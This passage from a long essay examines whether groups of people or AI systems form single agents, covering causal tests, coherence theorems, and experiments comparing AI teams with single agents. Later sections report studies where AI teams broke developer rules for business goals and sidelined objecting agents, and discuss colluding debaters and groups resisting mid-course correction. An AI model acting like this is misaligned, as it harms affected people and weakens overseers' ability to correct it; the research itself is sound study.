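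The third dispute concerns blame. List cites the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List would close such gaps by holding the company itself responsible. Spiegel replies that individuals always bear the punishment in the end. When American regulators fined Facebook about five billion dollars over privacy violations, employees or investors who knew nothing about the violations may have borne the cost.

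Spiegel is right that the theorem does not prove that groups have minds, because a simple counting rule can separate a group's decision from its members' opinions. Spiegel and List are closer than they seem on whether group agents exist, since both think we should believe in what our best scientific theories describe. They disagree about whether theories that mention only individuals can explain as much as theories that also mention groups. Spiegel expects AI-assisted research to improve the individual-only theories, although their descriptions may become very complicated.

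People who have to control a system can leave that question open. They need to know whether treating the group as one agent will predict what it does when circumstances change, and they can check this by experiment.

### From people to programs

The impossibility theorem applies to AI components as much as to people. If the three assessors were AI models, the same votes would produce the same contradiction. List also suggests we can view group agents as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people and procedures instead of electronics.

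But List notes that a firm's staff make up the firm, so its views depend on theirs, whereas designers merely cause an AI system to exist. He compares designers to the parents of an adult, whose views may have little to do with what the adult thinks. A group of AI systems depends on its components as a firm depends on its staff, but the people who set it up are like its parents. What they wanted is therefore a poor guide to the group's behaviour. If the group uses a premise-driven rule, each component's judgement about what the group should do is also a poor guide.

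### A test based on interventions

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) judge whether a group is an agent by comparing two models. A detailed model contains all the components, and a simpler model replaces several of them with a single chooser that has one goal. Researchers make a change in the detailed model, such as a new price, and work out how the components respond. They then translate the change into the simpler model and work out what the single chooser would do. If the two models agree for every change that can be translated, the group counts as a collective agent with that goal.

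The single chooser must always pick a policy that best serves its goal, given what everything else is doing. Its policy must also differ between at least two situations. Without this second requirement, a stone would count as an agent, because we could say that it is indifferent to every outcome and so anything it does serves its goal equally well. Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent that meets both requirements "non-trivial". Their test builds on one that Kenton and colleagues proposed for single systems and extends it to groups.

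Their main example is the actor-critic method, a common way to train AI systems by trial and error. An actor chooses what to do, and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims for a high prediction and the critic aims for an accurate one, so neither aims to obtain the reward itself.

Suppose that a benefit office uses such a pair to choose between a short and a long application form, and rewards it for every claim that the office settles within a week. With the short form, 80% of applications arrive complete, compared with 50% for the long form. The office settles 90% of complete applications within a week, but only 10% of incomplete ones. An accurate critic therefore predicts the following rewards:

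- Short form: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- Long form: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

The actor picks the short form. The office then improves the long form, so that 90% of applications using it arrive complete. Once the critic learns this, its prediction for the long form rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the actor switches. A single agent whose only goal was quick settlements would have made the same two choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the choices match whatever these percentages are.

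Kenton and colleagues had already suggested that we could see the pair as one agent, but had not explained why this was legitimate. The result matters for safety because a standard analysis of the separate parts shows that neither has an incentive to influence what happens to the applications, but the pair as a whole does. If a third form put off people with complicated cases and so led to more quick settlements, the pair would choose it.

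The proof covers changes to the forms and the settlement rates, but not to the critic. People with access to the critic can still stop the pair from behaving like one agent. For example, if the office froze the critic's predictions, the actor would keep using the short form even after the long one had improved.

### When a group cannot be an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under two conditions, components that never change their policies, whatever happens to the rest of the system, cannot together form a non-trivial agent. The simpler model must preserve every difference between the inputs that these components receive, and every change that someone could make in the simpler model must correspond to a change in the detailed one. Each component may still give different outputs for different inputs, as the award calculator does for different incomes. But a combination of fixed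 policies is itself a fixed policy, and a non-trivial agent has to adapt.

The proposition applies only to models that keep all the inputs. If a heating program follows a fixed rule based on the outdoor temperature, a model that leaves out the temperature will make the program seem to adopt a new policy every winter. This requirement makes the proposition hard to use for language models. A trained language model may stay fixed while people use it, but it acts on long instructions and reports of recent events. A model of the group that included all of this text would hardly be simple, and the proposition does not cover one that left most of it out. A team of trained language models might therefore still behave like a collective agent for practical purposes.

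Components that share a goal do not necessarily form a single agent either. Suppose two offices must each choose between an old and a new file format. Both want the pair to earn as many points as possible. The pair gets 1 point if both use the old format, 2 if both use the new one and none if they differ. If both use the old format, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay with it. A single agent would choose the new format for both. The offices therefore fail the test if each only responds to what the other is doing, but pass if each chooses on the assumption that the other will then adapt. Jørgensen and colleagues think such differences in reasoning may be especially relevant to AI agents, which may deal with copies of themselves or have access to each other's parameters.

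### Five countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens to show that agency can be a matter of degree. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from some pollution at home, though each additional unit helps them less, and they suffer from the world total. A citizen's satisfaction is a × q − b × q² − d × Q², where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d differ between citizens.

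The simulation reduced citizens' preference for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated where the votes would settle. The simpler model treated each country as one agent with a goal of the same form as a citizen's. A neural network was trained on 1,000 sets of changes to translate the citizens' new preferences into new goals for the countries. Jørgensen and colleagues then tested the model's predictions on 500 other sets and compared them with a baseline that always predicted no change in pollution.

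They tried three voting methods. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level that benefits them most in total. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under the random dictator method, the country picks one citizen at random and follows that person's preferences.

| Voting method | Error when countries are agents | Baseline error | Difference |
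|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves result was guaranteed. The citizens' satisfactions add up to a formula of the kind the simpler model assumes, so a country that maximises the total is an agent by construction. The median result is more informative because the method doesn't ensure that a country will act as if it had such a goal, yet the countries came close to doing so.

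The random dictator result shows, as the discursive dilemma does not, that a country can be consistent within each decision and still have no goal that lasts from one draw to the next. Each dictator has consistent views, but the next draw may bring a dictator with quite different preferences.

The baseline is easy to beat because it ignores every change to the citizens' preferences. A harder and more informative test would compare the agent model with an equally flexible model without agents. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simple assumptions over realistic ones.

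Their test also relies on the judgement of the person using it, who has to propose a goal, choose which changes to try and decide how large an error is acceptable. Several different goals may fit the same behaviour. The models describe where components settle but not how they get there, so they do not capture groups that keep learning and never settle. The test does not address whether a group deserves blame or can make the commitments that Pettit looks for.

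Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their framework to teams of language models, though they simulated only voters. One possible application is debate, a safety method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a judge can spot mistakes. Debate could fail if the two systems colluded and became a collective agent with a goal other than finding the truth.

### The benefit claim again

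On List and Pettit's account, the five programs that refused the benefit claim are not a collective agent. The chain has something like beliefs, although it holds two conflicting figures for the woman's income and has no way to choose between them. It has no goal that its parts adjust their behaviour to reach.

Yet none of the programs had endorsed the refusal, much as no worker would have voted for the electrocution guard. The ministry's rule is premise-driven, because separate programs settle the conditions and the decision follows from them. Such a result is therefore weak evidence of a mind on its own. The evidence would be stronger if the chain then revised its other records to fit the refusal, or changed its methods when a court overturned it.

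The causal test gives the same result. All five programs follow fixed rules, so they cannot form a non-trivial agent in any model that meets the proposition's conditions.

That could change if the ministry added two more programs to keep spending at 40 million euros a month. One forecasts the next month's spending for each possible fraud threshold, and the other picks the threshold whose forecast is closest to 40 million. They work together like the critic and the actor. In a recession, more people claim, so the second program lowers the threshold from 70 to 55. More claimants are refused, and spending stays the same. The five original programs still run on the same code, and the forecaster is designed only to be accurate, but the whole system now acts like an agent trying to meet a budget.

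An auditor could check this by changing something that affects the budget but is unrelated to fraud. For example, another ministry could agree to pay 5 million euros of the monthly bill. A system that only detected fraud would keep the same threshold, while one that adjusted its threshold to meet a spending target would raise it.

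## Does rational behaviour force a group to act on one set of goals?

The benefit system began to act like a single agent only because the ministry gave it a spending target. Some AI researchers have argued that a group of capable systems would develop a single set of goals even if nobody gave it one, because a group without one wastes resources. If they are right, dividing the work among many systems might only delay the point at which they act as a single agent.

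The argument relies on a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent weights each number by its probability and picks the option with the highest average. Suppose a new hospital is worth 10, a repaired one 6 and no hospital 0. The agent would choose a guaranteed repair over an even chance of a new hospital or none, because the repair is worth 6 and the gamble is worth 5 on average.

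In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit a utility function in this way if and only if they meet four conditions. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets them out:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
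- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it still does so when both carry the same risk of turning into Z.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when the chance of X is high enough, and worse than Y when that chance is low enough.

### Paying to go in circles

A group that votes can violate transitivity even though all its members satisfy it. Suppose three programs decide by majority how to spend a surplus, and they rank housing, schools and roads as the three deadlocked officials did. The money is set aside for housing. A consultant offers to redraw the plans for 1 million euros each time:

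| Proposed switch | Program A (housing, schools, roads) | Program B (schools, roads, housing) | Program C (roads, housing, schools) | Fees so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing to roads | No | Yes | Yes | 1 million |
| Roads to schools | Yes | Yes | No | 2 million |
| Schools to housing | Yes | No | Yes | 3 million |

As long as the programs rate each switch as worth more than the fee, the group ends up where it began, but 3 million euros poorer. The consultant can then start again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

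Thornley traces the use of such arguments in AI safety to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro. In the usual version, an agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to waste resources it cares about. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will avoid this waste, so they will maximise expected utility. People who argue this way often add that these systems would gather power and resist attempts to switch them off.

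### Harsanyi's theorem

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) describes the utility function a group would have if it met the four conditions. Economists still use this result. The original proof contained a mistake, but later authors repaired it, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem's assumptions. Every member's preferences meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, and so do the group's. The group also respects unanimity: if every member likes A at least as much as B, so does the group, and if at least one of them also prefers A, the group prefers A. Under these assumptions, the group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, with every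 weight positive.

A hypothetical example shows why formulas other than a weighted sum fail. A housing office and a health office share a team of inspectors. Having the whole team is worth 10 to either office, and having none of it is worth 0. Splitting the team is worth only 4 to each, because the inspectors spend so much time travelling. A group that wanted to protect its worse-off member would prefer the split to giving either office the whole team. Independence then requires the group to prefer the split to tossing a coin for the team, because it prefers the split to both possible results. But the toss is worth 5 on average to each office, so both offices prefer it to the split, and a group that respects unanimity must do the same. A weighted sum avoids this contradiction. With equal weights, the totals are 10 for either office having the team and 8 for the split, so the split comes last.

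A group might still reasonably prefer the toss to handing the team to one office, because the toss gives both a fair chance. This preference also violates independence. Greaves notes that critics since the economist Peter Diamond in 1967 have questioned whether the conditions for individual rationality should apply to a judgement about what is best overall.

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. If the housing office's weight were even slightly larger than the health office's, the housing office would get the whole team every time. Whoever sets the weights therefore has a great deal of control over the group.

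The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out. Suppose that under a proposed plan, the housing office gains 2 points and the health office loses 3 if claims rise next year, while the housing office loses 3 and the health office gains 2 if claims fall. The housing office is 80% sure that claims will rise, so it expects to gain 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 point. The health office is 80% sure that they will fall, so it also expects to gain a point. Both support the plan, although together they will lose a point whatever happens. Economists call this spurious unanimity, and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes how some of them have weakened the unanimity requirement in response. AI components that work from different data could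 easily agree to a plan like this.

Harsanyi's result applies to groups that already meet the four conditions. It does not show that a group of rational members will come to meet them.

### Drexler's objections

In a 2019 report, Drexler called the case for treating any system of rational AI agents as a single agent "extraordinarily weak". He pointed out that there is no standard way to combine utilities. An agent could multiply all its utilities by ten without changing any of its choices, so the numbers alone cannot show how much weight to give each agent's preferences.

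Rational agents may also fail to reach results they would all prefer, like the two offices that keep using the old file format. Sometimes users want agents to conflict, as planners and critics do in an open agency. Users can also question one service without the other, which would be impossible if the two were a single entity. Components that are fixed functions cannot negotiate or adapt to each other's purposes.

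Drexler added that a system can meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions without being ambitious. A program that does nothing meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because it has no chance to contradict itself. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) makes a similar point with chess programs, which play far better than people but consider only legal moves and never try to hack an opponent's computer. It recommends arguing directly about which kinds of AI are easier to build and more useful to deploy. On this view, we would learn little about a group's danger from proving that it had a utility function unless we also knew what the function covered.

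Drexler's arguments give little reassurance, however, about groups whose members can bargain.

### Two offices that each hold a veto

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a group can avoid exploitation without having a utility function. Suppose a payments office and an audit office jointly choose how local branches handle claims, and they value three procedures as follows:

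| Procedure | Payments office | Audit office |
|---|---|---|
| Basic check | 1 | 2 |
| Improved check | 2 | 3 |
| Fast track | 3 | 1 |

A branch switches procedure only if both offices gain, so it will move from the basic check to the improved one. But it will never move between the fast track and either of the others, because one office always objects.

Each office counts its share of any fee, so every switch they accept leaves both better off, and no series of such switches can return them to an earlier procedure with less money. Yet no utility function describes their choices. If refusing to switch meant that two procedures were equally good, the fast track would be as good as both the basic check and the improved check. Those two would then be equally good, but both offices prefer the improved check.

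The pair's preferences are *incomplete* because it has no preference between the fast track and the basic check, yet is not indifferent between them. Thornley explains how to distinguish this from indifference. If the pair were indifferent, a slight improvement to one option would make the pair prefer it, but when preferences are incomplete, it may not. If the fast track became slightly better for both offices, at 3.1 and 1.1, the audit office would still refuse to switch to it from the basic check.

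The pair's behaviour therefore depends on where it starts. A branch that begins on the fast track stays there, while one that begins on the basic check can end up on the improved one. Wentworth saw the same pattern in markets. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Soares describes two traders, one who cares more about peppers and one who cares more about mushrooms. Whether their market will trade 10,000 mushrooms for 25,000 peppers depends on which trader owns nearly all the stock.

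### Are there any coherence theorems?

Thornley examined the results that AI researchers had cited as "coherence theorems" and found that none of them proves that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid wasteful strategies. Waste and exploitation do not appear in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. The complete class theorem concerns wasteful policies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are complete and transitive. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, but three of them assume the fourth, completeness, so they work only if the case against incomplete preferences succeeds.

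The argument is roughly that an agent with the improved check might give it up for the fast track, since it prefers neither. For the same reason, it might then give up the fast track for the basic check, which is worse than what it had at the start. Thornley replies that nothing forces the agent to make both switches. It can follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. If it knows which offers are coming and can plan ahead, this rule protects it from every money pump of this kind without making it act against its preferences.

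Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, also argues that rationality does not require complete preferences. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up to Thornley's essay, makes the disputed claim more precise and proves that it is false in general. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, proved a version of Harsanyi's result that does not require completeness. In their version, the group's values are still a sum of its members' values, but those values need not be single numbers, so the group can leave some options unranked.

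### What the vetoes cost

Soares accepts that a group with vetoes can be safe from money pumps, but he objects that it passes up gains. In one of his examples, a market can make two trades. In the first, Alice would lose 1 pepper and Bob would gain 2 mushrooms. In the second, Alice would gain 3 peppers and Bob would lose 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would have one more pepper than before. Soares expects capable agents to find a way to do this.

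*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) claims that members with vetoes have a reason to strike deals in advance, and that these deals move the group towards one utility function. This argument changed Wentworth's mind. The paper's example is pizza toppings, but the two offices can also illustrate the argument.

Suppose 20 branches that use the basic check could switch to the fast track, and 100 branches on the fast track could switch to the improved check. With both vetoes in place, no branch switches. If both offices gave up their vetoes over these switches, all 120 branches would switch. The audit office would gain 100 × 2 − 20 × 1 = 180 points. But the payments office would lose 100 × 1 − 20 × 2 = 60 points, so it would refuse the deal.

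Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. The audit office gives up its veto for certain, and the two offices hold a draw when they sign that gives the payments office a one-in-five chance of giving up its own. On average, 20 branches move from the basic check to the fast track, and 20 move from the fast track to the improved check. Each office can expect to gain 40 − 20 = 20 points.

Whatever the result of the draw, the pair now acts on a single ranking. If the payments office gives up its veto, the improved check comes first, the fast track second and the basic check last. If it keeps its veto, the basic check is still last and the other two tie. A utility function can represent either ranking. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a group can gain from a deal like this whenever it prefers one option to another but ranks neither against a third, so only groups that already act on a utility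 function would have no such deals left.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replies that an agent can avoid this waste without completing its preferences if it compares whole plans at the start, rules out any that are worse than another available plan, and chooses freely among the rest. He compares it to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule has arbitrarily picked one and started walking, we can predict where it is going, but this does not mean that it preferred that one all along.

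Wentworth answered that safety depends on what the agent does after it chooses a plan. From then on, the agent behaves as if its preferences were complete, and it might resist anyone who tried to change its course. A group of AI systems that followed Petersen's rule could be divided while it chose a plan and then act like a single agent until the plan ended. The theoretical difference between the group and a single agent may therefore be of little use to people who need to correct the group partway through.

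### What a designer could withhold

Wentworth and Lorell do not present their argument as a rigorous proof. They assume that the group's members can make any binding deal they like, that bargaining does not break down, that members think about the future when they make a deal, and that members expect the same offers to arrive. Soares adds that the members need a shared idea of a fair split, because their utilities alone do not determine one.

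A designer could withhold several of these conditions, at a price:

| What the deal needs | How a designer could prevent it | What that would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Binding promises | Make it impossible for components to give up their vetoes | Branches stay on the basic check |
| Foresight | Use components that judge each offer separately and remember nothing | Components cannot accept a small loss now for a larger gain later |
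| Free communication | Allow only fixed forms to pass between components | Components cannot discuss a conflict in their records |
| Shared forecasts | Give the components different data | Some components decide with less information |

Some of these restrictions may not work. Wentworth and Lorell note that members with different forecasts could make bets or sell each other insurance, which might make a deal possible again. Blocking side payments may not be enough either. Soares imagines that Alice and Bob will face one of two trades, each equally likely. One gives Alice $1 million and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. Even if they could never pay each other, they could agree beforehand to accept whichever trade came, and each would expect to gain about $500,000.

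It is also hard to say in general when members would gain from joining a group. In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that the field lacks a good mathematical description of agents made of other agents. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) offers a partial description. In it, a group benefits all its members if each member expects to do at least as well under the group's combined beliefs as under its own.

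Even if the components never bargain, someone else may arrange the deal for them. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a designer, or the training process, could complete a system's preferences before it starts work. They also suggest that an outsider could arrange the deal in return for a share of the gains. The ministry might see 20 branches stuck on the basic check and impose the same contract itself, simply for efficiency. To keep the two offices divided, it would have to leave those branches where they are and give up the 20 points that each office could expect to gain. The loss from keeping the vetoes grows as more such deals become available.

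## Do teams of AI agents perform and behave as well as one agent?

People who plan to divide work among AI services assume that a team can do what one agent could do alone, and they tend to expect well-behaved agents to behave well as a team. Since 2025, researchers have tested both assumptions by giving the same tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same base model. The teams did far better on some kinds of work and far worse on others, and in several tests they broke rules that the same model usually followed on its own.

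### How mistakes add up

Suppose an office splits each benefit claim into five subtasks, and each subtask goes wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them makes the decision wrong, the office gets 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6% of claims wrong. A checker that caught four in five errors would cut each subtask's error rate to 1%, and the share of claims decided wrongly to 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%.

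One agent that did all five subtasks could make the same mistakes, so this arithmetic doesn't show that either arrangement is better. In a team, one agent can check another's work, but passing work between agents can also introduce new mistakes. A checker built on the same base model may miss the same errors, as with the five copies of one reviewer. If it caught only one error in five, each subtask would still fail 4% of the time, and the office would get 18.5% of its claims wrong.

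### One agent against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four team designs. In an independent team, agents work alone and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, members debate until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct exchange between members.

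The experiment tested 260 configurations, covering nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Every design had the same tools, instructions and total amount of computation, so a team could not score higher just by using more computation. Many earlier comparisons lacked this control. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, describes an experiment in which single agents matched or beat several kinds of team at multi-step reasoning when both used the same amount of computation.

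The table gives the single agent's success rate and the change, relative to that rate, when a team did the work:

| Tasks | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
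| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

In financial analysis, centralised teams succeeded 63.1% of the time, 80.8% more often than one agent. Decentralised teams did best at web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Across all designs and tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but the results varied widely.

Records of individual runs help to explain the results. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, an agent has to look up the recipe, put six blocks in the right places and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between them used computation the team needed for reasoning. Financial analysis is much easier to divide among agents. One agent studied news and regulation, another read the company's filings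 and a third looked at its operations, while a single agent had to do these tasks one at a time and covered less material.

Only some steps in a benefit claim depend on others. The identity check can run at any time, but the award and the fraud score have to wait for the income figure.

Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They tested models on software repair and command-line tasks, and this threshold fitted 15 of the 16 pairings of a model with a task type, although each pairing used only 20 tasks. On office tasks, however, decentralised teams did better than a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time.

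The statistical support for the threshold is also weaker than it first appears. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to all 260 configurations and checked its results in two ways. As expected, systems do better on tasks where a single agent does better, and this effect passed both checks. The 45% figure depends on a different term, which describes how the value of extra agents changes as the single agent improves. That term did not pass both checks. The threshold is a plausible rough guide for the models in the study, but the evidence is too weak for a ministry to treat it as a general rule.

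### How far errors spread

Kim and colleagues estimated that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid ones and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures are estimates, based on the records of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The number of failed tasks rose far less. On average, a single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, a centralised team 53.7% and an independent team 63.0%, which is 1.18 times the single agent's rate.

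Error amplification had no significant link to success (p = 0.658) in the regression, which accounted for other measures, such as how much work a team did for each success. So the study does not show that the spread of errors caused the differences between designs.

It does give some evidence that checking helps. One common mistake was to ignore a fact that an agent had already established. An award calculator would make this mistake if it overlooked a payslip that another component had found. The rate of such omissions was 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. But adding more channels of communication led to more coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

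### Longer jobs and newer models

Kim and colleagues gave each attempt only about 4,800 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and their largest teams had nine agents. With so few tokens, each message between agents leaves fewer for reasoning. In two experiments from late 2026, newer models worked on much longer tasks, and teams did better.

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to write new versions of 200 computer programs that behaved like the originals. The agents could run each original but could not see its code. In teams, a lead agent could delegate to workers that saw only their own subtasks. Teams performed better than single agents but cost three to seven times as much.

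Most of that extra spending improved the results very little. A lead that delegated only the planning did as well as one that delegated every stage, at half the cost. Planning mostly meant trying out the original program, which many workers can do at once. Extra workers helped much less with writing the code, because the lead had more files to fit together. On a smaller set of tasks that came with an outline of the program, delegating the coding helped most.

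Leads also often acted on partial results or finished before their workers had reported, when they had only brief instructions and could keep working while the workers were busy. This saved time but lowered scores by about six points compared with a lead that had to wait. Telling the lead to collect every report eliminated the difference.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 100 agents working alone with 100 agents working in ten teams of ten in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. The agents had 12 hours each on 12 tasks, which ranged from chip software to mathematical proofs, and an automatic scorer selected the best result for each setup. Team members shared a forum but had no manager or assigned roles. The best team beat the best solo agent on 10 of the 12 tasks. On a task that involved writing a long, computer-checkable proof, the best team scored 54.8 out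 of 100 and the best solo agent scored 19.0.

A simple calculation explains why ten tries can beat a hundred. On one task, single agents scored 52.1 on average with a standard deviation of 11.8, while teams of ten scored 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 tries is typically about 2.51 standard deviations above the average, and the best of ten about 1.54. The expected best scores are therefore:

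- 100 single agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7
- Ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1

The teams get fewer tries, but their average try is much better. A team of 100 agents gets only one try, and it did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested it. Large teams also tend to settle on one approach too early. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. This copying helps small teams, but it leads large teams to stop exploring.

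When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager, the teams did worse on all three reported tasks than the same number of agents working separately. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of one another's discoveries only through it. But orchestrators don't always do harm. Centralised teams had the best results in financial analysis. Samway and colleagues' leads also beat agents working alone, although they did much of the work themselves and had more money to spend than a single agent.

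The two experiments give conflicting evidence on the 45% threshold. Wang and colleagues found that, with a stronger model, teams gained less on tasks a single agent already did well, as Kim and colleagues would expect. But Samway and colleagues found the largest gains on the easier programs.

The small teams' success also depended on the automatic scorer. A computer can check a mathematical proof or time a piece of chip software, but no program can reliably pick the correct decision from the answers the ministry's ten teams give to a disputed benefit claim.

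### Why teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways teams of AI agents fail. Experts read records from seven popular systems for building AI teams and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. An AI model then applied the same labels to a larger collection, which grew to 1,642 runs. The teams failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, depending on the system, but they used models that developers have since replaced.

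The first group consists of faults in the system's design, such as when an agent steps outside its role or fails to recognize when to stop. In the second, agents fail to work with one another. For example, an income lookup agent might find two conflicting figures and pass on only one, or an award calculator might ignore a warning about the figure. The third group consists of failures in checking. Checkers in the study often made only superficial checks, such as confirming that a program compiled without testing whether it did its job. A checker would make the same mistake if it confirmed the name and date on a refusal letter but not the amount the refusal was based on.

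Changing how the teams worked raised success rates by 9.4% in one case and 15.6% in another. Bad design therefore caused some of the failures, but many others remained after it was fixed.

Two of the 14 problems have persisted in newer systems. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult stronger models, applied the same 14 labels to more than 1,600 failed runs. The most common errors were ignoring another agent's input and checking a result incorrectly. Both errors can make a team behave worse as well as succeed less often. For example, an agent's objection that a plan is illegal has no effect unless another agent reads it and acts on it.

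### When well-behaved agents form a company

A *behaviour specification* is the set of published rules that a developer trains its model to follow, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that follows such rules when working alone still follows them in a team. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and most of the experiments used the company's models.

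They wrote 12 tasks in which breaking the rules could help to achieve a business goal. In ten of them, an AI consultancy advised a client, and each scenario was based on a large enforcement action by a different US federal agency. One client, for example, was a regional bank that wanted more customers and higher profits. Countrywide Financial, a real lender, had pursued similar aims through discriminatory lending and settled for $335 million.

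The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns all ran on the same model and exchanged emails before one of them wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the list of roles and had to imagine the discussion before writing its own proposal. An AI grader gave each proposal two scores from 0 to 1, one for business value and one for how well it followed principles taken from Claude's constitution. Shen and colleagues call the second score "ethics", though it measures only whether a model follows its developer's rules.

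The other two tasks went to an AI software team, in which a project manager divided the work among coding agents. The first was to build a system that recommends 50 news articles and gets as many views as possible. The researchers set the view counts so that false stories tended to get more. The second was to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A quarter of the patients had sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

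With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics in all three settings. The gap was widest in the consultancy, where teams scored 0.55 higher on business and 0.48 lower on ethics.

An AI grader might score proposals higher just for using cautious language, so Shen and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if the client carried them out. The crowdworkers gave teams an average of 0.38 for ethics and single agents 0.72. This gap is large, though smaller than the one between the AI grader's averages of 0.42 and 0.85. Crowdworkers' scores reflect ordinary moral judgement more than expertise in ethics or law.

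Refusals explain only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores between single agents and teams. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect score. But after the researchers removed every refusal, single agents still led by 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale, down from 2.92. In a scenario about selling painkillers, for instance, single agents averaged 5.16 and teams 3.42.

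### How the teams lost their scruples

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and describe two mechanisms. The first begins when a manager divides up the task. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part without considering ethics. A single agent saw the whole problem and always reasoned about ethics explicitly.

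The same thing happened in the software team. In 30 of 50 runs, a single agent building the news recommender combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters. In 37 of 50 runs, the teams used a language model without such safeguards. When a manager asks a coder to predict which articles will be popular, the request leaves out whether those articles are true.

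The second mechanism is that objections had no effect. When an agent in the consultancy raised a concern by email, its colleagues carried on with their subtasks and then stopped writing to it. The agent that compiled the proposal heard mostly from agents still taking part. This also helps explain why teams refused less often, since agents that declined to work on a proposal dropped out of the conversation while the others finished it.

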